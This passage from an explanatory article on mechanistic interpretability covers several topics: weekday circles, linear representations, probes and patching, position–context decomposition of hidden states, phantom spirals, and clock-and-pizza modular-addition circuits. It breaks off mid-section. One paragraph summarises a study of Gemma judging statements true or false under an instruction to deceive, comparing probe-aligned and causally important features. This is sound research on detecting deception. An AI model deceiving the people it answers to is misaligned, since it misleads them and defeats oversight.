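# Decomposing hidden states into interpretable components to explain multi-dimensional representations

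## Hidden states, directions and circles: the background

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Inside the network, each piece becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that usually encodes many facts at once. Decomposing such a vector means writing it as a sum of simpler vectors, each tied to something a person can name. Most of the components researchers have named are single directions, along which some quantity grows or shrinks. A few seem to need two or more dimensions, and the best-known example is the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle.

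Take the prompt "Two days from Monday is". Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, put this question and 48 others like it to three small open models. To answer "Wednesday", a model needs a vector at the last word, "is", that favours Wednesday over the six other days. Explaining that vector would mean writing it roughly like this:

vector at "is" = average over all such prompts + a part for the starting day + a part for the number added + a part for the answer + a remainder

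Engels and colleagues use the letters α, β and γ for the starting day, the number added and the correct answer. Each named term in the sum is a component. A good explanation leaves little in the remainder. It should also meet a much harder requirement, which is to predict the model's answer after someone replaces the component for Monday with the one for Thursday.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

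Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a starting vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers (small ordinary neural networks) work on each token's vector separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds the result, so after layer *L* a token's vector is

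$$h^{(L)} = \text{embedding} + \text{everything that layers } 1 \text{ to } L \text{ have added}$$

This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. A hidden state has a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

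The embedding of "is" contains no information about Monday. Attention layers must have moved any information about Monday in the last hidden state there from an earlier token, and the model must have combined it with "two" at some point.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* shows that a change to the residual stream can affect later layers in complicated ways, even though the stream is a sum and people often call it linear. Adding a vector *v* at layer 5 does not simply shift the hidden state at layer 20 by *v*, because every layer in between receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly, which changes the later terms of the sum as well. Experiments show that additive edits often work, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

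### Concepts as directions

The layer-by-layer sum is exact, but few of its terms mean anything to a person. The sum that interpretability researchers want has concepts for terms. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues give the usual form of the idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature of the input has its own fixed direction in the space of hidden states, and the hidden state is a weighted sum of those directions:

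$$h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_3 v_3 + \dots$$

Here $v_1$ might be a direction for "this text is French" and $x_1$ the strength of that feature on the current token. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

A model surely represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which features use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so more of them fit. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, with some overlap. Five directions spread evenly round a plane are 72 degrees apart,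 so a feature at strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A threshold can discard these small false readings as long as few features are active together, which is why the sum has to be sparse. With thousands of dimensions the overlap is much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

A plain sum of vectors doesn't record the order of the items. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same concepts and would get the same sum. They fix this by multiplying each item's vector by a vector for its position before adding. Weekday prompts mostly avoid the problem, because "Monday" can only be the starting day and "two" can only be the number of days.

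### Seven days on a line and on a circle

A single direction works well for representing a quantity that runs from low to high, such as latitude. If a hidden state moves further along some direction as a town's latitude rises, then similar latitudes get nearby vectors, and the lowest and highest latitudes get vectors that are far apart, as they should.

Suppose the days of the week are placed along one direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Monday and Tuesday are 1 apart, but Sunday and Monday are 6 apart, even though they are also consecutive days. Rearranging the days doesn't solve this. If consecutive days are equally spaced and no two days share a position, every step from one day to the next must go the same way along the line, so the step after Sunday can't lead back to Monday.

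With two dimensions the difficulty disappears. Give day *x* the coordinates cos(2π*x*/7) and sin(2π*x*/7), a pair known below as the circle functions:

| Day | *x* | cos(2π*x*/7) | sin(2π*x*/7) | Distance from Monday on the line | Distance from Monday on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2 | 1.56 |
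| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4 | 1.95 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5 | 1.56 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 6 | 0.87 |

On the circle, Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Adding days is also simple, because each day is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. Two turns from Saturday lead back to Monday, whereas on the line, adding two days to Saturday gives position 7, which doesn't correspond to any day.

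A model could also give each day its own direction, with all seven at right angles to each other. This keeps the days distinct, but every pair is the same distance apart (1.41, for directions of length 1), so the distances don't reflect the order of the week.

### Is a circle linear?

In the hidden state, a weekday circle would appear as cos(2π*x*/7)·*v*₁ + sin(2π*x*/7)·*v*₂, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two fixed directions. Whether this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and for a while people debated this using different definitions.

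Engels and colleagues took the hypothesis to be that every feature is one-dimensional, and offered circles as the exception. Chris Olah, a co-author of the superposition paper, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had combined two claims: that each feature is a single direction, and that features combine by addition and get stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. A circle does not fit on a single direction, but it can satisfy the second claim. The seven points for the days of the week lie in a plane, the contribution from that plane adds to the rest of the hidden state like any other term, and a stronger "Tuesday" sits further out along the same ray from the centre. Engels and colleagues have since accepted the distinction. The final version of their paper has "One-Dimensionally Linear" in its title, and they concede in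 a footnote that the circles are linear in the sense of occupying a low-dimensional flat subspace.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It still lists weekday circles among the counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that all features are single directions. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that months can form an ordered circle when a network only compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features. A clean circle in a plot is therefore not enough to determine what the basic unit is.

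Olah suggests looking for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" sits between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes more sense to speak of one circular feature than of seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues tried something similar on Mistral 7B, with phrases such as "very late on Monday", and the points shifted towards the neighbouring day. They also propose a statistical test for an irreducible feature, one that cannot be split into simpler features. Most practical work requires less evidence than this, because the usual tools need only the plane containing the circle.

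### Four tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If we plot the height and arm span of a hundred people, the points lie along a slanted band. The first component runs along the band and corresponds to overall size, while the second, much smaller, separates people with long arms for their height from people with short ones. Engels and colleagues ran PCA on the hidden states of the starting-day token, and at many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the first two components showed the circle. However, PCA ranks directions by variance alone, without using any information about days, and Olah warns that what looks like noise outside the first few components may be essential to the true geometry.

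In linear regression, the researcher guesses which functions of the input might explain the hidden states, then finds the weighted sum of these explanation functions that best predicts the states. R² is the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Suppose seven hidden states, one for each day, lie exactly on the circle in the table. Regressing them on the day number, 0 to 6, gives an R² of only 0.33, while regressing them on the two circle functions gives 1. Seven one-hot functions ("is it Monday?", "is it Tuesday?" and so on) would also give 1, but they would do so for any arrangement of seven points. Their perfect score shows that the hidden states depend on the day, but not what shape they form. Engels and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a method, explanation via regression, which keeps adding functions until little variance is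 left unexplained.

R² alone doesn't show how much the unexplained variance matters to a network's output. Zhang and McCoy approximated the hidden states of small networks that copy or reverse sequences, with an average R² of 0.94. When they ran the networks on the approximations, the output was still right 99.97% of the time, so the unexplained 6% hardly mattered. In another network, the unexplained variance could determine the answer.

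A probe predicts a label from the hidden state. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and predicts the label with the highest score. The direction a probe uses can differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" that used (1, 0) would give 1 for "cat" but also 0.6 for "happy". A probe that used (1, −0.75), which is neither feature's direction, would give exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

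How well a linear probe works also depends on how the information is labeled. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, so the first probes had missed information that was already there.

Patching is the only one of the four methods that intervenes in the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states. They then run it on a second prompt that differs in a single respect, overwrite a chosen hidden state, or part of one, with the saved version, and check how the answer changes. With "Two days from Thursday is" as the source and "Two days from Monday is" as the destination, a successful patch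 of the day component should change the answer from "Wednesday" to "Saturday". Because the two prompts differ only in the day, the experiment can't reveal which parts of the model cause it to answer with a weekday.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying a part from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary. But if either of two parts can produce the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Real models have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components replaced about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed.

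### Present or used

PCA, regression and probes can show that information is present in a hidden state, but they can't show that the model uses it, which requires an intervention. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation forms from the claim that the model uses it, and argue that researchers should state which one they are making.

The features that align with a probe can differ greatly from those that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They used a linear probe for truth and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few directions, or features, in a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the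 model's answer was to each. The top hundred features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally small set that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12% flipped by removing features high on both measures and 8.5% by removing those high only on alignment. Alignment with the probe alone is therefore a poor but not worthless guide to which features drive the answer.

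*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case in open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models were asked how often a letter occurs in a word, with one, two and three equally common as answers, and did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes could recover letter counts from the early and middle layers. A few components near the end of the models, mostly MLP layers, suppressed the correct answer.

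Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing randomly among the seven days would get 7 right on average.

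## Splitting hidden states into position and text

A shape like GPT-2's weekday circle proves little until we know where it came from. The simplest decomposition of hidden states is a good way to investigate this, because it uses only averages and requires no guess about what a model encodes.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed language models thousands of passages, each 512 tokens long. They wanted to separate the part of a hidden state that depends on the token's position from the part that depends on the passage. If $h_{c,t}$ is the hidden state at position *t* of text *c*, after some chosen layer, they write

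$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

With *C* texts and *T* positions, the parts are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

Averaging the hidden states at position 50 across thousands of texts cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves what tokens at that position have in common. Averaging the hidden states within a single text leaves what its tokens share, such as the topic. Whatever neither average captures goes into resid, so the equation holds for any data, including random numbers, and only the sizes and shapes of the parts can be informative.

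### Two texts, three positions

Suppose hidden states had just two coordinates, and we had two texts of three tokens each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean | ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 9) | (3, 6) | (6, 9) | (4, 8) | (0, 3) |
| Text B | (1, 3) | (5, 0) | (6, 3) | (4, 2) | (0, −3) |
| Mean | (2, 6) | (4, 3) | (6, 6) | μ = (4, 5) | |
| pos | (−2, 1) | (0, −2) | (2, 1) | | |

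For text A at position 1, the averages predict (4, 5) + (−2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 9). The actual state is (3, 9), so resid is (1, 0). Resid is (−1, 0) at position 2 and (0, 0) at position 3. Text B has the same resid values with the signs reversed.

Statisticians have long split ordinary numbers this way, using two-way analysis of variance. For example, the yield of a plot of land is an overall mean plus an effect of the fertiliser, an effect of the soil and a remainder. Here the two factors are position and text, and the response is a vector, so the same calculation applies to each coordinate separately. In the table, the squared distances of the six states from μ add up to 86, of which position accounts for 28, text for 54 and the remainder for 4.

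In this vocabulary, pos and ctx are main effects, each of which depends on one variable. The remainder is the interaction. It is nonzero in the example because moving from position 1 to position 2 changes the first coordinate by 0 in text A and by 4 in text B.

A field trial with several plots for each combination of soil and fertiliser can tell interaction from noise. Song and Zhong have only one hidden state for each text and position, so everything else ends up in resid, including which word the token happens to be. They acknowledge that this part is not negligible and leave it largely unstudied. (The whole calculation is also a regression on one-hot functions for position and text, which explanation via regression generalises to functions of any kind.)

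### Position in GPT-2 and in Llama 2

Song and Zhong applied the split to four pretrained models released between 2018 and 2023, all small by today's standards. These are their averages over layers:

| Model | Texts | Where position enters | Estimated rank of pos | Relative norm of pos | Cosine between pos and ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | added to the embedding | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
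| BERT | OpenWebText | added to the embedding | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | inside attention | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenWebText | inside attention | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | WikiText | inside attention | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The rank is the estimated number of directions in the positional part that stand out from noise. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and its positional vectors occupy about 11 of them.

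The relative norm compares the size of the positional part along its strongest direction with the size of the centred hidden states along theirs. It isn't a share of the variance, so 0.84 does not mean that 84% of a GPT-2 hidden state is about position. The gap between GPT-2 and Llama 2 is large, probably because the models receive position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Llama 2 adds nothing to the hidden state and only adjusts the attention layers according to the distance between tokens, so any positional part must come from the layers. On OpenWebText, Llama 2's relative norm is 0.04 before the first layer and 0.15 after it.

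The average also doesn't show that the relative norm falls sharply in GPT-2's last layers. On OpenWebText it stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, drops to 0.63 at layer 10 and is below 0.08 at layer 12. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position at that point, because the final hidden state only has to produce a prediction.

If position and text lie at right angles, a researcher can edit one without disturbing the other. Song and Zhong describe the two as nearly orthogonal, which is fair for GPT-2 and BERT. But they estimate that the cosine between them would be about 0.1 by chance, and BLOOM and Llama 2 exceed that. On WikiText, Llama 2's cosine averages 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees, and varies widely between layers.

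The text part groups passages by document. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, the ctx vectors of passages from the same document have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents. The separation is much weaker for Llama 2 on WikiText, where the averages are 0.60 and 0.47.

### The spiral

When Song and Zhong plotted GPT-2's positional vectors on their first two principal components, the points formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, in layer after layer. GPT-2 learned its position vectors from scratch, whereas the original 2017 transformer used a fixed code of sines and cosines. The learned vectors rely more on low-frequency waves than the fixed code does. The residual stream also doesn't seem to carry the same spiral through the layers unchanged. For random tokens, GPT-2's hidden states grow about 110 times longer between the embedding and the last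 layer, and their cosine similarity with the embedding is close to zero from layer 1 onwards.

Song and Zhong also got a similar curve from meaningless text. When they gave BLOOM sequences of randomly chosen tokens, the estimated rank was 10.4, compared with 10.2 on real text.

Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, also reported a helix of positions in the encoder and decoder of a translation model. A replication, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), found the GPT-2 helix again, but its plot for a LLaMa model showed a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud of later ones.

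Song and Zhong's own stable rank measurements also support this. Stable rank is the total squared size of the positional part divided by its squared size along the strongest direction, so a perfect circle would score 2 and a straight line 1. GPT-2 scores about 1.9 at most layers, but Llama 2 scores 1.00 in its early layers after the embedding. About nine directions may stand out from noise in those Llama 2 layers, but one is much larger than the others, so "spiral" is a poor description of the positional part there.

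### Why a smooth sequence looks like a spiral

Song and Zhong also proved a theorem that explains the shape. Take the positional vectors, scale each to length 1, and write the cosine between every pair into a *T* × *T* table *G*, known as the Gram matrix. *G* is smooth if moving one position along barely changes the cosines. For any number of waves *k* and any order of smoothness *m*, there is then a *k* × *k* matrix of weights *B* such that

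$$\frac{1}{T}\left\|G - F_k B\,(F_k B)^\top\right\|_{\text{op}} \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\left\|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde{G}\right\|_{\max}$$

The columns of $F_k$ are *k* slow cosine waves over the positions. The left side is the error from rebuilding *G* out of those waves alone. On the right, Δ measures roughness. With *m* = 1, this is how abruptly *G* changes between neighbouring positions, and with *m* = 2, how abruptly that change varies. ($\tilde{G}$ is *G* extended by its mirror images, so that the edges don't count as jumps.) With *k* = 10 and *m* = 2, the factor in front is 6/6400, or about 0.0009. If the roughness is 20, the error from rebuilding *G* with ten waves is below 0.02, while *G* itself can't exceed 1.

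If slow waves reconstruct *G*, then, up to a rotation, every coordinate of the positional vectors is approximately a weighted sum of those waves. Ten waves span at most ten dimensions, which explains the low rank. Plotting one slow wave against another gives an arc, a loop or a spiral. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies account for 95% of the positional table, and the ten lowest account for 99.7%.

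The proof does not rely on language or transformers. It applies to any sequence of vectors that changes gradually enough, and statisticians have found the same curves in data that encode nothing.

The purest example is a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the principal components of a walk with many more dimensions than steps. For a long walk of *n* steps, the *k*-th component traces the wave cos(π*kt*/*n*) over steps *t* and accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a clean arch, which could be mistaken for a finding even though the walk has no underlying structure. Simulated walks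 of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these formulas.

The waves appear because, for a long walk, the matrix that the method analyses has nearly constant values along each diagonal, and the principal components of such matrices are waves. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes the same effect in patches of photographs and adds that it holds exactly only in the limit. With real data, the components are only approximately sine waves.

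Several fields discovered this independently. Psychologists call the arch the Guttman effect, and many statisticians call it a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) applies a close relative of principal component analysis to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005, and finds two horseshoes, one for each party. It also shows mathematically that points evenly spaced along a line produce a horseshoe whenever only the distances between near neighbours are reliable.

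As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, Novembre and Stephens showed that smooth gradients in the principal components of genetic data can arise simply because people are more closely related to those who live nearby. Researchers had previously interpreted such gradients in European DNA as traces of ancient migrations. Shinn (2023) warned neuroscientists about a similar problem, "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) note that high-variance components plotted against each other often form shapes that seem interpretable.

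Phantoms have a recognisable form. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. That paper examined a network trained on nuclear physics and found that its vectors for the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't produce this split, because the split puts neighbouring numbers far apart. Another safeguard is to look for the same pattern in a measurement that doesn't involve principal components. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) took a trend in its curves seriously only because the network's losses on unfamiliar data also showed it.

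GPT-2's spiral looks like a phantom, since most of its strength is in the lowest frequencies. It is therefore good evidence that neighbouring positions get similar vectors, but weak evidence that the model has built a special code for position. The weekday circle differs in that it closes. Items ordered along a line form an arch with its ends apart, so a circle requires the vectors for Sunday and Monday to be similar. Even this similarity may not require a special code if it is already present in the statistics of how people use the words.

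Smoothness may still help the model attend to nearby words. Song and Zhong point out that if the positional part of an attention score is highest at a token's own position, smoothness makes it high for the neighbours too. In more than 43% of GPT-2's attention heads, the positional part peaks at the token's own position for over 80% of positions.

### Addition, where the curve breaks

Song and Zhong also trained a small four-layer transformer on nothing but sums written as text, such as "a+b=c", with numbers of five to ten digits. Its positional table was full of jumps. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of it, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The network got more than 99% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, but with shorter numbers it failed badly:

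| Digits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position added to the embedding | 32.6% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| Position inside attention | 35.6% | 13.4% | 20.0% | 38.5% |

They believe the positional part's lack of smoothness is an intrinsic bottleneck for arithmetic. The experiment doesn't establish this, since they never made that part smooth to see whether accuracy improved.

Some of the jumps may also have a simpler source. In these sums the first five characters are always digits, and the sixth is the first that can be a plus sign. Averaging over texts removes the effect of the tokens only if every position has roughly the same mix of tokens. Otherwise, pos also contains part of the difference between a digit and a plus sign, so it isn't purely positional. The mix varies much less between positions in long passages of ordinary prose.

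### Removing the positional part, and stretching it

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used interventions to test whether a model uses its positional part, which the work above does not settle. They further trained several variants of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, including one that receives no information about position. They computed μ + pos for each position, as Song and Zhong had done, and called the sum a positional vector.

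The variant without position information still developed positional vectors. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive ones. By the seventh layer, all positions had them, which suggests that the early tokens serve as anchors for the rest.

To check, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the hidden states inside attention and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. The intact model's perplexity was 7.56. It rose above 1,000 when the first four tokens lost their positional vectors, but only to 8.20 when those tokens lost everything else. Removing the positional vectors of tokens 4 to 256 raised it to 13.36. So the model depends heavily on the positional vectors, at least at the start of a text.

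The same vectors offer a way to extend the context window, the length of text a model can handle. These variants had trained on 2,048 tokens, and beyond that length their positional vectors drift away from anything seen in training. Dong and colleagues subtracted the positional vector at one early layer and put back a stretched version:

$$\hat{h}_{t} = h_{t} - p_{t} + \alpha\,\hat{p}_{t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the old positional vector and α is a multiplier slightly above 1. To double the window, the method spreads the old sequence of vectors over twice as many positions, so that position 1,005 gets roughly the vector that belonged to position 505. The first four tokens keep their original vectors.

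On a collection of books, the variant without position information had a perplexity of 11.9 at 2,048 tokens, the original length, and over 1,000 at 4,096. Stretching the vectors brought the perplexity at 4,096 down to 15.6, slightly better than the 17.1 from an existing method that rescales attention, but raised it at the original length to 13.5. At 8,192 tokens, with a different setting, stretching gave 73.8, worse than the existing method's 46.6. Dong and colleagues tested stretching only on small models they had trained themselves. Even so, the drop in perplexity at 4,096 tokens is evidence for the decomposition of a kind that a plot of a spiral can't provide.

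### What the averages leave behind

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of remainder that Song and Zhong left unexamined, applying the same two-way split to words and grammatical classes. The researchers collected hidden states from six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters for 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk". Each word appeared at least ten times in each class. This repetition let them separate a real interaction from the noise of individual sentences, which Song and Zhong could not do.

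At the deepest layer, the word accounted for 66 to 85% of the variation among the averages, depending on the model, and the class accounted for 4 to 8%. The interaction between word and class accounted for 10 to 24%, so the average for "walk" as a verb is not simply the sum of a "walk" component and a "verb" component.

Houghton and colleagues then removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general from each hidden state, and trained a probe on what remained, one word at a time. In the largest model of each family, the probe still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. However, some interaction may come from the network rather than the language. When they trained small non-linear networks on an artificial language with purely additive effects, 45% of the runs showed a detectable but very small interaction, compared with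 the 5% expected by chance.

In the weekday sums, the interaction matters even more. Each of the seven starting days occurs once with each of seven numbers, so it leads to every answer exactly once. Any component for the answer therefore cancels out when we average over either the numbers or the starting days. Even if a model represented "Wednesday" perfectly after "Two days from Monday is", a split into main effects would put the whole answer component in the remainder. Describing that component requires adding functions that depend on the day and the number together.

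## How models add: circles in small transformers and a helix in larger ones

The clearest account of how a network combines two inputs into an answer component comes from a transformer that can only add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. They then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds.

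### The clock algorithm

The network puts numbers on circles and adds them by turning, as people do with hours on a clock face. For a frequency *k*, which is a whole number, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* then sits at angle *wa*, and the calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

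$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights give every candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). The score is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.
4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

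Only step 2 multiplies one input by the other. In step 3, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed weights, so a matrix is enough.

The weekday circle can serve for a worked example modulo 7. Saturday is 5, and we want the day four days later. The circle functions for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97, and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. Step 2 gives

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22

sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.87 + 0.09 = 0.97 (after rounding)

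The point (−0.22, 0.97) is Wednesday, number 2, and 5 + 4 = 9 does leave a remainder of 2. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The second row shows why one circle isn't enough. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that on a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer also get high scores. With 113 numbers and frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

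### How much the five frequencies explain

The matrix that turns the MLP's activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the activations are 44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), which is about 44 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) by the identity from step 2. Along each of the ten directions, a multiple of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) accounts for 93 to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million scores.

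Like the answer in the weekday sums, these components are pure interaction, so a split into main effects would miss them.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the scores with the five-cosine formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
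| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably. The network did slightly better without the 5% of variance that the formula misses.

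The decomposition also explained the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on its training pairs without them. After about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs rose, performance with only the five frequencies began to improve, while performance without them stopped improving and began to get worse. The circles had been forming while the memorised answers were still in place. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed those answers.

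### The pizza algorithm

A network can start from the same circles and add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights that didn't depend on the input. Ordinary attention makes multiplication easy because it multiplies weights computed from some tokens by vectors computed from others. With fixed weights, the second network had to rely on its MLP, whose neurons set negative values to zero. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, but multiplication is harder for them.

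The second network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here *E* is the pair of circle functions for a number. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices, each with its own answer, hence the name "pizza". The angle of the line is half the angle of the answer, and the network doubles this angle using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*.

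For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). The first output coordinate is 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the second, 0.79. The point (−0.14, 0.79) lies at an angle of 100 degrees, and the answer, 2, lies at 103. (The circuits that Zhong and colleagues found in trained networks use a more complicated approximation than this two-term version.)

The scores differ from the clock's by one factor:

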